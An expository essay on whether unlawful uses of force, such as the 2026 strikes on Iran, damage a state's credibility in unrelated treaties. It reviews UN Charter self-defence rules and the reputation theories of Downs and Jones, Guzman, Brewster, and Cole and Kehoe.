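# Whether use-of-force violations damage a state's credibility in unrelated agreements

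## What does it mean for a state to lose credibility?

A state's credibility is the degree to which others believe a specific promise or threat it makes. Governments depend on being believed more than firms or citizens do, because no court backed by a police force enforces treaties between states. Direct punishment for breaking international law is rare, so scholars often use reputation to explain why states mostly obey it. A government that breaks its word may later find few others willing to sign treaties with it. Rationalist legal scholars usually measure the harm a state suffers from a breach as exclusion from future treaties, according to *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the *Washington University Global Studies Law Review*.

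An unlawful armed attack is one of the most serious breaches a government can commit. It is hard to tell whether an attack also makes other states trust the attacker less in unrelated agreements, such as those on tariffs or fisheries, partly because people use "losing credibility" to mean several different things.

### The rule on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars member states from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. One of the two exceptions is Article 51, which preserves states' inherent right to defend themselves, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Security Council at once, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace.

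The other exception is authorization by the Security Council. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then call for measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications, or for military action if it considers those measures inadequate. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. A use-of-force violation is therefore military force against another state that is neither lawful self-defense nor authorized by the Council.

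Lawyers disagree mostly about when a state may act in self-defence. A few read Article 51 so strictly that a state must wait until it is attacked. The more common view lets a state act against an attack that is about to happen. A panel convened by the UN Secretary-General took this view in *A more secure world* (2004), which says that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The panel opposed rewriting or reinterpreting Article 51. Washington had hoped for an explicit endorsement of pre-emption, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, but the panel said states should take urgent threats that were not yet imminent to the Security Council.

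This allowance does not cover preventive strikes, which are meant to stop a danger that may arise later, when no attack by the target is imminent. The usual example is bombing a weapons program. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, gave the majority's reasons for calling such strikes unlawful in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), written the month both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. He argued that if a state may strike to stop an attack that could come on some unknown date, self-defense becomes almost the same as preventive war.

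Gill also found little sign that governments had accepted an exception allowing force against weapons programs. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, governments generally agreed that it had broken the law, and even the United States did so. Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor drew little protest, but Israel and Syria had kept the matter secret, and Gill does not count silence as consent to a new rule. The ban on force is widely accepted as a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may exempt itself, so nearly every government would have to agree to a new exception.

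A minority of states and scholars reply that an enemy close to a nuclear weapon may give no useful warning, leaving a state to choose between striking at the last opportunity and not striking at all. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen make a related complaint in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026). They argue that, with the Security Council paralyzed, the majority rule obliges a state to wait until a possibly fatal attack has happened or is about to. This is a serious objection to the rule but a weaker argument about what the rule currently is. Shany and Cohen themselves report a broad consensus among international lawyers that the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026 went beyond self-defense. More than 100 experts based in the United States signed a letter to the same effect, *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*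 (Just Security, 2026).

The American government disagrees. In *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the State Department's legal adviser described the campaign as the latest round of an ongoing armed conflict, which the United States had joined both at Israel's request and in its own defense. So the label "violation" usually reflects the prevailing legal reading, and seldom an admission by the state. This matters because a state's reputation depends on what foreign governments think, and they do not always agree with the lawyers.

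### Reputation for what?

An actor's reputation is what others believe about how it tends to behave, based on its past actions. Credibility applies to a particular promise or threat, and reputation is only one of the things that affect it. Other governments may well believe a state with a dreadful record when it promises something it plainly wants to do anyway.

*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones 2002) notes that legal writers have used "reputation" in two senses: how far a state counts as an honorable member of the international community, and how reliably it keeps its commitments. A reputation for compliance, the belief that a state keeps its legal commitments, is reputation in the second sense. Downs and Jones added that nobody had produced a theory of how the two senses connect. An invasion could ruin a state's standing as an honorable member without giving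 a foreign trade negotiator any new information about whether it will stick to a tariff schedule.

A reputation for resolve, by contrast, is the belief that a state will fight or accept losses to get its way. Politicians very often mean this when they speak of "credibility". After a few Haitian security men turned back American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, an American policymaker reportedly lamented the damage to his country's credibility. The United States had broken no promise to the Haitians, but he feared that it had looked easy to scare off.

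One act can push a state's reputation for carrying out threats and its reputation for keeping promises in opposite directions. A government that bombs its neighbor without legal cause gives everyone a reason to take its next threat seriously, and perhaps also a reason to doubt its next promise. A defender of the strike can say it "restored credibility" while a critic says it "destroyed credibility", and both can be right. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review article in *World Politics*, criticized scholars of reputation for concentrating on resolve and neglecting other kinds of reputation. Findings about whether states that back down invite new challenges therefore offer little help in determining whether states that break the law can still make treaties.

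### Four ways a breach can hurt later agreements

Suppose country A invades country B, and over the next two years A finds it harder to reach agreements on other subjects. An issue area is a subject on which states make agreements, such as trade, arms control or the environment. Spillover is the effect of conduct in one issue area on trust or cooperation in another. A's trouble looks like spillover, but it has at least four possible explanations.

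After watching A break a basic legal commitment, other governments may trust it less to keep its commitments in general, and so may want better terms or no deal.

B may retaliate by canceling contracts, closing its airspace to A's airlines and blocking A in organizations they both belong to. It can do this without changing its opinion of A's reliability. Downs and Jones also count as retaliation the penalties that an international organization imposes for a breach of the agreement it manages.

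Third countries may punish state A in one issue area for what it did in another, to make it change course. A may lose an agreement through such a linkage penalty even if the country imposing it is quite sure that A would have honored the agreement.

A violation may also weaken the ban on force itself. If an invasion passes without much consequence, governments may conclude that the ban no longer protects anyone, and plan accordingly. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to Shany and Cohen, argues that successive American administrations have stretched the idea of self-defense since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also argues that if the ban fell into disuse, international law in every field would be in doubt, because treaties presuppose that states keep their territory and settle their disputes peacefully.

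Such damage would affect everybody's agreements, including those between countries that never attacked anyone, and other states might trust A as much as they trust its neighbors. The evidence that this is happening is ambiguous. Canada and Australia backed the 2026 campaign against Iran within hours, and Germany and Japan declined to judge its legality. That could mean that governments care less about the rule than they did. It could equally mean that they dislike Iran and do not want to anger Washington, two motives that Shany and Cohen allow for.

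Only the fall in trust is a loss of credibility. The other three effects can harm a state as much or more, but they work differently, and a government that confuses them will choose the wrong remedy. Downs and Jones give the example of researchers who find states cooperating, who often credit reputation and conclude that more transparency about who complies will produce more cooperation. If those states comply because they fear reprisal from the victim, publicizing breaches will achieve nothing. The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished these motives in 1984, writing that governments follow rules for reasons of reputation, from fear of retaliation and out of concern about precedents. His concern about precedents corresponds roughly to the weakening of the rule.

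### Telling lost trust from punishment

Retaliation is fairly easy to recognize because it comes from the victim. The reactions of third countries are more informative but harder to interpret, since these countries could reduce cooperation with the violator out of distrust or to punish it. Downs and Jones proposed distinguishing the two motives by where a state cuts back. A state that has lost trust acts defensively and pulls back where another breach by the violator would hurt it most, while a state that is punishing acts offensively and pulls back where doing so will hurt the violator most.

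Suppose state A invades state B just as state C is about to sign a trade deal with A. Under the deal, C would scrap its tariffs on A's steel immediately. In return, A would supply C with natural gas for twenty years, and C would close its own import terminal. Relying on A's gas is much riskier for C than cutting the tariffs. C could restore the tariffs the day A cheated, but if A cut off the gas after the terminal had closed, C would be left without heating.

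If C now distrusts A, it is likely to worry about the gas supply, so it will keep the terminal open and ask for a shorter contract, but it may still go ahead with the planned cut in steel tariffs. If C wants to punish A, it is likely to refuse the tariff cut, which A's steelmakers were counting on, but it may buy as much gas as before because it needs the fuel. When C freezes the entire deal, as governments often do, an observer can conclude very little about its motive, because refusing the gas both protects C from a cutoff and deprives A of the income.

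In that case, C's behavior outside the deal can help. If C distrusts A, it should also be hedging wherever else it depends on A, including on matters that get no press coverage. The way the freeze ends is another clue, though this one extends Downs and Jones's reasoning and is not in their article. Coercion comes with a demand, so if C lifts the freeze on the day A's troops leave B, it was probably punishing A. A government that had stopped believing A would want further safeguards, such as deposits or inspections, before relying on A again.

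Downs and Jones applied the distinction to sanctions on Iraq for violating its weapons-inspection agreement with the UN, and on South Africa in the last years of apartheid. They argued that the sanctioning governments wanted the target to change its conduct and did not expect it to default on its loans or cheat on a trade treaty. In their best example, the United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record, without also threatening to oppose its participation in environmental or arms agreements. Most other countries made no threats at all. A real collapse of trust in China would have drawn opposition from more countries and across more agreements.

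The test has limits. Downs and Jones were writing about treaty breaches, not unlawful force, and they supported the test with examples rather than systematic data. It also assumes that governments calculate, but a cabinet facing an angry public may cancel whichever agreement is most visible, which is neither hedging nor skilled coercion. And a country can distrust and punish at the same time. Still, the test directs attention to what third countries do about their own exposure to the violating state. That is better evidence than their speeches, since governments commonly say "we can no longer trust them" when imposing a penalty.

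### How unrelated is "unrelated"?

Agreements can be unrelated to a use of force to different degrees. If a state bombs a rival's nuclear plants, a pledge not to bomb them again or a deal to limit the nuclear program would be on the same subject. A treaty on missiles or troop levels would concern a different subject in the same field, security. Agreements on tariffs, fisheries or double taxation would belong to different fields. Downs and Jones, who hold that states have several reputations, would distinguish even between separate treaties within a single field.

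Whether an agreement is unrelated to a use of force depends on the partner as well as the subject. A fisheries treaty with the country that was bombed has nothing to do with bombing, but that country has good reason to refuse it, if only out of anger. A missile treaty with a distant state that took no side is close in subject but not in partner. For the strongest version of the claim that unlawful force damages credibility to hold, a government on another continent, with no stake in the war, would have to trust the attacker's tariff promises less than it did before. Evidence that the victim no longer trusts the attacker's security promises, which few would dispute, does not establish that. The reasons for distrust are plainest when both subject and partner are close, as in talks about limiting a weapons or AI program with the government whose program the other side has just bombed.

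## Why might one violation damage trust in every agreement?

The single-reputation view holds that a state has one general reputation for keeping its word, so a breach anywhere lowers trust in all of its commitments. On this view, if a state bombs a neighbor, even a fisheries ministry on another continent would have reason to trust it less as a treaty partner. Downs and Jones, who reject the view, call it the traditional one. Its supporters wrote mostly about broken treaties and unpaid debts, and their reasoning applies to an unlawful attack only if other governments see the attack as a broken promise. That is a small further assumption, because the UN Charter's ban on force is itself a treaty promise.

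### Reputation as collateral

A treaty often requires a government to keep a rule even when breaking it would be to its advantage. The government's partners have to guess whether it will comply, and they are more likely to expect that it will if it has something to lose.

A state's reputation may connect its agreements. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that even a selfish government might keep a rule against its immediate interests to protect its reputation, including with states outside the agreement. Abram and Antonia Chayes put still more weight on reputation in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). In a passage that Downs and Jones quote, they doubted that tit-for-tat was the most important kind of exchange within international organizations. They wrote that a member that goes back on its word "compromises in some degree its reputation as a reliable partner" and so puts the other benefits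 of membership at risk.

The law professor Andrew Guzman built a theory around reputation. His *Reputation and International Law* (2006) argued that a state with a good reputation for compliance can make believable promises, and that other states will give up more in return for them. If two countries offer the same cut in pollution, the one that others expect to deliver can ask for more. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, a review of Guzman's later book *How International Law Works* (2008), used the word "collateral" for what a state puts up when it makes a legal commitment. If the state breaks the commitment, other governments consider it less reliable, and it then gets fewer or worse agreements.

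Distrust also has an advantage over retaliation as a deterrent. A government that retaliates often hurts itself, for instance by giving up trade or breaking an environmental treaty it wants everyone to keep. It can trust the violator less without hurting itself, and so can every other government that hears of the breach. Guzman therefore thought that reputation could sustain even large multilateral treaties. Brewster pointed out that this works only if a breach in one area damages a state's reputation in others. Shutting a polluter out of the next climate treaty would be bad for the climate, so the penalty has to come in another area, such as trade talks.

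Some governments seem to act out of concern for their reputations. In the 1840s American states agreed to repay foreign creditors who could no longer sue them in the federal courts, and the economist William English explained this largely by reputation. Some countries kept following a tuna-fishing program that protected dolphins after suspending their formal participation, and the lawyer Richard Parker guessed that they wanted to remain reliable negotiating partners. Both examples, which Downs and Jones cite, suggest that governments care about their reputations, but neither shows that a government has a single reputation across all subjects. The American states may have worried only about their next loan, and the fishing countries only about their next fisheries deal.

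### When the loss should be large

In Guzman's model, a state's reputation changes only when it does something others did not expect. Suppose observers believe that state A will honor a treaty if the burden of compliance is no more than 10, and that state B will do so only up to a burden of 4. If an obligation carries a burden of 7, observers expect A to keep it and B to break it, so neither reputation changes if they do. Observers think less of A if it breaks the obligation and better of B if it keeps it. At a burden of 50, observers expect both states to break the obligation, so neither reputation suffers when they do.

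The same reasoning explains why a state cannot build a reputation by keeping easy promises. In Guzman's example, Iceland and Lesotho would earn no credit for honoring a treaty not to invade each other. A government fighting a civil war also loses little credibility by neglecting an environmental treaty in districts too dangerous for its inspectors.

Guzman therefore expects the largest loss of credibility when the rule is clear, the breach is grave and deliberate, and many governments know about it. If the rule is vague, governments can honestly disagree about what the state promised, and they can't judge a state by a breach they don't know about. An open invasion with no plausible legal excuse meets all these conditions.

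Governments argue over how others should interpret a breach. Morse and Pratt (2019) described how the violator offers the least damaging account while journalists, activists and foreign leaders offer harsher ones. A government that calls its attack self-defense is partly trying to protect its reputation by persuading others that it interpreted the rule differently rather than ignored it.

The model also gives a reason to expect war to damage a state's credibility less than the gravity of the offense would suggest. Guzman wrote that strong incentives override the law more often in national security than in trade. If foreign governments already assumed that a state would attack when it felt sufficiently threatened, they may condemn the attack without learning much about the state from it.

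### Character or strategy

None of this explains why a state should have a single reputation rather than, say, one for trade and another for arms control. Downs and Jones found no detailed justification in the literature and reconstructed two possible ones.

The first explanation is national character. A state may have some lasting trait, such as its leadership's ideology or its geopolitical position, that makes it more or less cooperative, so each breach is evidence about how it will behave in every agreement. Most people reason this way about a colleague who steals from the petty cash. This reasoning also gives the single-reputation view much of its appeal in cases of unlawful force, since a government that will break one of the gravest rules seems unlikely to respect a tariff schedule. Guzman's version is about impatience. According to Brewster, Guzman inferred in his book that a state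 that commits a breach cares less about the future than others had thought, which would make it a worse partner on many subjects, though he expected the damage to be weaker in areas further from the breach.

The second justification is that a government may strategically keep all its promises, including ones it would like to break, because a reputation for reliability benefits it over the long run. If it then breaks one, others may conclude that it has abandoned this policy and doubt its commitment to every agreement. Supporters of the view usually describe governments calculating the value of a good reputation, which fits this justification better than the idea that governments have a fixed character. Neither justification easily explains why states keep some treaties much better than others.

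The damage should last longer if other states blame a trait of the country rather than a government's strategy, because a new government may bring a new strategy but cannot so easily change the country's traits. Brewster made a similar point about the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. She argued that if foreign governments blamed that administration's views, a successor with different views could repair the damage fairly easily, but if they blamed a constitutional system that gives presidents great freedom in wartime, repair might be impossible in the short term.

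### A debt model with a general reputation

Economists had by then built a formal argument for a general reputation. In *Models of Sovereign Debt*, Cole and Kehoe (1997) wanted to explain why governments repay foreign lenders who have little power to make them pay.

The usual explanation for why governments repay their debts was that a defaulter could not borrow again. In 1989, Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed that this explanation fails if a defaulter can still deposit money abroad at the market rate of interest. Such a government can skip a repayment, save the money, and draw on its savings when it would otherwise have borrowed. Losing access to loans then does it little harm, and lenders who foresee this will not lend. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that governments must repay because of direct sanctions. Cole and Kehoe replied, citing English's historical evidence, that creditors had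 seldom used such sanctions in the twentieth century.

Cole and Kehoe called the reputation in the older models "partial" because a default damaged trust in the government only among lenders. They made it "general" by adding other people who have to trust the government's promise about how heavily it will tax them, such as foreign companies that drill oil wells or citizens who open shops.

Their model has two kinds of government. A "normal" one breaks a contract whenever it gains by doing so. An "honest" one cares about the same things but suffers an additional large loss if it breaks any contract. Outsiders cannot tell which kind is in office, so the government's reputation is the probability, p, that they assign to its being honest. Let q be the probability that a normal government would honor its contract. When outsiders see the government pay, they raise their estimate to p / (p + (1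 − p)q). With p at 10 percent and q at 50 percent, one repayment raises the estimate to about 18 percent. A single default reduces it to zero, because an honest government never defaults. Bankers and oil companies draw the same conclusion, so a government that cheats either group loses the trust of both.

Spillover alone is not enough to make governments repay. In Cole and Kehoe's model, a government with two identical groups of lenders could still borrow practically nothing, because defaulting on both doubled the gain from default along with the cost. The second relationship has to bring benefits year after year. Suppose a government owes 105, its investors' continued trust is worth 40 to it each year, and it values money 5 percent less for each year it has to wait. Two years of trust are worth 78, so it would default if only two years were at stake, but three years are worth about 114,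 so it would repay. Cole and Kehoe proved that a sufficiently patient government will borrow and repay exactly as if it could commit itself to repaying, until a fixed number of periods before the model ends. This holds even when outsiders think the government is very unlikely to be honest.

Cole and Kehoe's real-world example was Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10 percent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies, one of which he eventually nationalized. Investors moved money out of the country faster, and in 1987 he announced a plan to nationalize the banks and insurance companies. Cole and Kehoe concluded that his first actions had ruined his general reputation for respecting property and contracts. That is a reasonable reading of one briefly told case, but the investors feared that García would do to them what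 he had already done to other businesses, so the case gives little indication of how they would have reacted to a president who paid his debts and invaded a neighbor.

Cole and Kehoe showed that the second relationship could be a mutual defense pact like NATO, so one reputation can cover both loans and security promises. The promise in their version, though, is to help an ally at war, not to refrain from starting one. Their result also requires outsiders to believe there is some chance, however small, that the government is of a kind that hates to break any agreement, whatever its subject. Cole and Kehoe acknowledged that other kinds of uncertainty about governments would produce no spillover. If lenders think that some governments are scrupulous about money and others about borders, they have no reason to raise interest rates after an invasion.

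### When everyone's promises lose value

Ingrid Brunk, a law professor then publishing as Ingrid Wuerth, made a separate argument in *International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era* (2017) that breaches in one field of law lead to trouble in others for all states, not just the violator. She called this a "broken windows" theory of international law, after the idea in policing that visible disorder encourages crime by making it seem that nobody is in charge.

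Her examples of broken windows are violations of human rights rules. International law bans torture absolutely, yet one observer she cites concluded that torture occurs in more than 90 percent of countries. In 2010 and 2011, governments submitted on time only 16 percent of the reports they owed to the UN's human rights treaty bodies.

The short summary *Does International Law Have a "Broken Windows" Problem?* (Brunk, 2017) describes several ways such breaches could weaken other rules. One is reputational. If states come to expect breaches from one another, every treaty will need more monitoring, and some will no longer be worth negotiating. This argument assumes that a state's reputation in one subject carries over at least partly to others, which Brunk considers plausible. Another comes from legal theorists Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, who argue that widespread disregard for a stated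 rule creates a sense of hypocrisy and weakens people's fidelity to law.

Brunk applied existing theories to human rights law and did not measure whether, for example, trade treaties became harder to conclude as torture continued. She calls the comparison with policing very imperfect. Frédéric Mégret, replying in *Having It Both Ways*, doubted that such a broad claim could stand. Applying the claim to unlawful force extends it further, although a tolerated invasion is a far more visible breach than a late report.

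Even if Brunk is right, such damage falls on the legal system and not on one state's credibility, as does a weakening of the ban on force. If two countries that had no part in an invasion later insist on expensive inspections before signing an arms treaty with each other, the invasion has lowered their credibility as much as the invader's. The invader also suffers only a small share of the harm, so fear of that harm would hardly have stopped it. Damage to the legal system may even limit the damage to later invaders' reputations. On Guzman's reasoning, a breach hurts a state's reputation only if others expected better of it, and each tolerated invasion would lower what governments expect of every state.

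## Why might the damage stay within one area of law?

Around 2000, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its bills at NATO. Downs and Jones wrote that officials at each organization knew about the US payment record at the other but cared little how reliably the United States paid its debts in general. They based their plans on its record with their own organization.

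Downs and Jones argue that a state has several reputations, one for each kind of agreement. If they are right, other states may trust a government's tariff and fisheries promises as much as before even after it unlawfully bombs a neighbor, contrary to the view that a state has a single reputation. Their article is about broken treaties, though, and applying the theory to an unlawful attack requires some extra assumptions.

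### Why states break agreements they wanted

Most theories of cooperation explain why states comply, but Downs and Jones wanted to explain why states occasionally break treaties they signed willingly and keep in most years.

Their answer is that the cost of compliance fluctuates. Benefits can fluctuate too, but they hold them constant for simplicity. A state complies while an agreement is worth more to it than compliance costs, and breaks the agreement when the cost rises above that value. Suppose a fishing treaty is worth 20 a year to a state, and keeping its boats within the quota normally costs 12, so the state complies. If a bad season and angry port towns push the cost up to 25, it cheats until the anger passes. A trade pact worth 200 to the same state would survive a rise of that size.

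Downs and Jones drew on Abram and Antonia Chayes to explain where these costs come from. The Chayeses had blamed most violations on ambiguous treaty language, governments' limited capacity to carry out their promises, and unforeseen social or economic change, and thought deliberate exploitation much rarer. These causes affect some treaties more than others. The convention on trade in endangered species requires far more work from American customs officers, who have a huge country and heavy border traffic to watch, than from Swiss ones. A mild recession may affect a government's loan repayments and human rights record in different ways, and hardly affect its compliance with a pesticide agreement.

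States could in theory prevent all this with harsher penalties. A treaty might provide that a single breach ends it forever, which game theorists call the "grim strategy". Real treaties almost never go that far. One explanation is that nobody would believe the threat. For example, a group of oil producers might agree to limit output and to abandon the deal for good if anyone cheats. One of them cheats to pay for putting down a rebellion, and the deal collapses. After a few years of low prices, the cheater's president points out that everyone is losing money and proposes starting again. The others have every reason to accept, and each of them could have foreseen this at the start.

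Downs and Jones preferred the simpler explanation that governments want some room to break their own agreements. Scholars had argued that members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), accepted weak enforcement because each expected recessions in which it would need to protect an industry from imports. They set penalties high enough to discourage constant cheating but low enough to allow a breach in a bad year. If so, a government that raises a tariff during a recession and accepts the penalty is behaving roughly as its partners expected when they wrote the rules, and they have no reason to think it has stopped caring about its promises.

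### What a breach tells other states

This account of why states break agreements limits what others can learn from a violation. Downs and Jones argued that observers should lower their estimate of a state's reliability only for agreements that are affected by the same or similar sources of fluctuating cost and that the state values no more than the one it broke.

The same-cause condition is the more intuitive one. If a recession led a state to break a tariff agreement, another recession may lead it to break a second tariff agreement, but the first breach is weak evidence of whether the state would break a treaty on nuclear testing.

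Under the value condition, breaking an agreement gives observers reason to doubt only less valuable agreements that face the same pressures. When a state breaks an agreement worth 50 to it, observers learn that the burden of complying exceeded 50. The state would also have broken an agreement worth 30 under the same burden, but it might well have kept one worth 200.

The Haitian episode illustrates the condition. Downs and Jones doubted that the policymaker who lamented the damage to American credibility then urged anyone to call Germany and reassure it of American protection. They thought it would never have occurred to the Germans that Washington valued its commitments in Haiti and Germany equally.

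This implies that reputation protects strong states more than weak ones, at least in trade agreements and alliances, where a state can cheat one partner and keep its promises to another. Large states are usually more valued partners, so when a violator cheats a small state, they can assume it would be more reluctant to cheat them. Other small states learn the most from the violation, because the violator probably values them about as little as it valued its victim.

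### The size of the spillover

A numerical example makes it easier to compare the same-cause condition with the single-reputation view. The numbers are invented and do not come from Downs and Jones.

Suppose observers think a state is either unreliable, with a 0.4 probability of breaking a certain kind of agreement each year, or reliable, with a 0.1 probability. They consider the two equally likely, so they estimate the risk at 0.25 a year. If the state then breaks such an agreement, they raise the probability that it is unreliable from 0.5 to 0.8, because an unreliable state was four times as likely to do so. Their estimate of the yearly risk for another agreement of the same kind rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

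If observers also gave a risk of 0.25 to an agreement on another subject, their new estimate for it depends on how likely they think it is that the same cause drives breaches of both agreements. If they see an even chance, the estimate is halfway between 0.25 and 0.34, or 0.295. If they are sure there is no shared cause, it stays at 0.25. In general the risk is 0.25 + 0.09*s*, where *s* is the chance of a shared cause. The single-reputation view in effect sets *s* close to 1 for every agreement, while strict segmentation sets it to 0 outside the area of the breach.

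These differences affect the terms a state can get. A partner that would lose 100 from a breach needs to gain at least 33 from a kept agreement to accept a 0.25 risk of breach, 42 to accept a risk of 0.295, and 52 to accept a risk of 0.34. So even in a half-related agreement, the violator's partner needs to gain about a quarter more.

The two camps therefore disagree largely about how big *s* is for a given pair of agreements. Downs and Jones said that little was known about how closely the costs of different agreements move together. They guessed that trade agreements were fairly "central", because a recession affects compliance in many other fields. They thought security agreements could also be considered central, because a major security shock is likely to affect trade and human rights agreements. They expected breaches of environmental and human rights treaties to have narrower consequences.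 On their theory, security is therefore one of the areas from which damage is most likely to spread.

### How good is the evidence?

Downs and Jones's main evidence is that the same government can comply well with one treaty and poorly with another, sometimes within a single field. They argued that if every breach endangered every agreement, states would comply more overall, and that it would be irrational for other states to notice these differences and ignore them.

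A single reputation would also produce uneven compliance, which weakens this argument. In Guzman's model, observers with a single estimate of a state's reliability still expect it to keep promises that are easy to keep and break those that are hard to keep. Ignoring an agreed border may start a war, while ignoring a human rights treaty may benefit the leaders who do it, and Guzman thought nobody would expect the same compliance rate in both. Uneven records therefore show only that incentives to comply differ between agreements, which both sides accept.

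Evidence about how observers react is more useful. The UN and NATO bills are one case. Another is the Kosovo war, when NATO governments fought Yugoslavia while the United States and the European Union were quarreling over bananas. Americans complained of European protectionism and a weak commitment to multilateralism, but according to Downs and Jones this did little to hinder the allies in conducting the war. The example fits their theory, but it is an easy test. Hardly anyone would expect a dispute over bananas to break up a military alliance, and the value condition rules it out anyway. A harder test would be whether a grave security breach damages a state's credibility when it makes a modest promise about trade.

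They also observed that the literature contained virtually no examples of a breach in one area jeopardizing a state's reputation in every other. That is some evidence against the single-reputation view, since the view was popular and its supporters had a motive to find such cases. But damage to every other area is an extreme case, and scholars could easily have missed a breach that made two or three unrelated agreements somewhat harder to reach.

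Experiments on a related question give the same-cause condition some indirect support. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* tests whether a leader's choices at home change what people expect of that leader in an international crisis. Its theory is that the effect depends on how closely the stakes of the domestic choice resemble those of a crisis, and on how prominent the domestic issue is. In conjoint experiments, in which participants judge profiles whose details vary, many domestic choices had significant effects. These experiments concern behavior in crises, not the keeping of treaties. The results are also evidence against a strict version of segmentation, because participants drew conclusions about foreign policy from domestic politics.

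### States without a record

Downs and Jones made an exception for new states, and for new regimes that others see as a sharp break with the past. They gave the example of a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails to build a website. A customer who has known him for years concludes that he is bad at programming, but still trusts him to look after the house and pets over the winter. If he has just moved to the neighborhood, the customer has no record of his reliability in other matters, and may decide that he is untrustworthy and cancel the house-sitting as well.

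A record also makes each breach less informative. In the invented example above, observers began with no idea which type of state they faced. If they had first watched it keep its word for ten years, they would have put the risk at about 0.105, and one breach would have raised it only to about 0.119.

New governments have good reason to behave well at first, since partners are likely to test them with minor agreements before risking important ones. Downs and Jones thought this would raise compliance only slightly worldwide, because there are few such states at any time and most soon build up separate records in different areas of law. Those records form quickly in trade and human rights, where governments often have to choose whether to comply. They take longer to form in security, because an ally may go decades without having to honor a defense pact. Downs and Jones suggested that this was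 partly why security scholars argue so much about reputation.

They also admitted that their theory is hard for governments to apply. A foreign ministry must track another state's record treaty by treaty, estimate how much that state values each one, and judge which costs rise and fall together. For many treaties the information is poor, and much of it comes from governments' reports on themselves. A ministry without the time or staff for this may rely on a general impression, and the other state would then have something like a single reputation in practice.

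### Brewster's doubts

Brewster agreed that a breach may tell observers little about other subjects, but she had deeper objections to treating a state as a single person with a single reputation. Her critique appeared in *Symposium on Andrew Guzman’s How International Law Works* (2009), a set of responses to Guzman's book. The symposium's editors described reputation as the book's most novel and controversial element.

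Governments decide whether to break the law, but the state bears the consequences after they leave office. A government with two years left has reason to consider only the agreements the state would lose in that time. An American president may therefore care more about the country's reputation in the first year of a term than in a re-election year. Political parties last longer than leaders, but they too have to win the next election. Researchers can't assume that a government planned as far ahead as it lasted. Gerhard Schröder was chancellor of Germany for more than seven years, but most commentators had expected him to lose in 2002. A dictator may care a great deal about his country's reputation when he feels secure and not at all when he faces a revolt.

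This objection is strong, but it is about deterrence. It explains why a leader might order an unlawful attack even if the attack will make the country's promises less credible for a generation. It gives no reason to expect a smaller loss of credibility.

She also argues that other governments can easily observe elections, so they may attribute a breach to the leader who committed it and expect the successor to behave differently. In her Guantánamo example, they might instead blame the range of policies American voters will support, and the United States could then recover over several elections. If they blamed the constitutional system, a government would have little reason to work on a reputation it could barely change.

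Brewster also argued that a breach in one area can make compliance elsewhere more likely. If a Green party wins an election, other states may expect the new government to break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules but to keep its environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor did. The breach would come from a change in policy goals and would not be evidence of how much the government respects law in general. The same might be true of some uses of force. NATO bombed Serbia without the Security Council's authorization, and an independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". A government that breaks the rule on force to stop a massacre could plausibly be a better partner than most in a human rights treaty.

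Brewster's last objection is that reputation explains nothing if scholars can adjust it after the event to fit any result. Guzman allowed that damage to a state's reputation can be large or small depending on the subject, the regime and the information available. When the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of WTO law, his theory could equally support the claim that it had shown disregard for all international agreements or that it had damaged its reputation only on politically sensitive trade such as steel and textiles. In *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), Brewster concluded that scholars were using reputation as an "error term", the part of a statistical model that absorbs whatever the explanation has missed.

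Downs and Jones's theory is less open to this charge, because a researcher can say in advance which agreements become burdensome for the same reasons as the broken one. This helps only if the researcher actually does so, because almost any two agreements have something in common if one looks for it afterwards, and it is hard to tell how much a government values a treaty except by whether it complies.

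### The replies

Guzman responded briefly in the same symposium, but some of his earlier arguments also apply to these doubts. In 2006 he answered Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who had cited Downs and Jones as one reason to be skeptical that reputation sustains cooperation among many states. Guzman agreed that states may have several reputations but denied that this makes reputation unimportant. Suppose the United States wants many future trade deals and few environmental ones. If its trade reputation depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade breach damages that reputation more than it would if observers also counted its conduct in other areas. The United States then has a stronger incentive to comply with trade agreements and a weaker one to comply with environmental agreements.

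This argument answers Goldsmith and Posner well, but it doesn't support the view that unlawful force damages trust on unrelated subjects, because it defends reputation by assuming that the damage stays within one area. If a state's trade reputation depends only on its conduct in trade, bombing a neighbor doesn't affect it. Guzman considered such complete separation implausible, but left open how much damage crosses from one area to another, and whether the boundaries run between subjects, between governments or between pairs of countries.

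He was more specific in his 2008 book. Brewster quotes a passage from it that compares the fading damage to ripples on a lake. In the invented example, this means that *s* falls steadily as agreements get further from the breach. That seems more realistic than either extreme, but it does not specify how fast the damage fades, which was her complaint about the theory. It also does not explain her Green party example, in which the effect elsewhere is positive.

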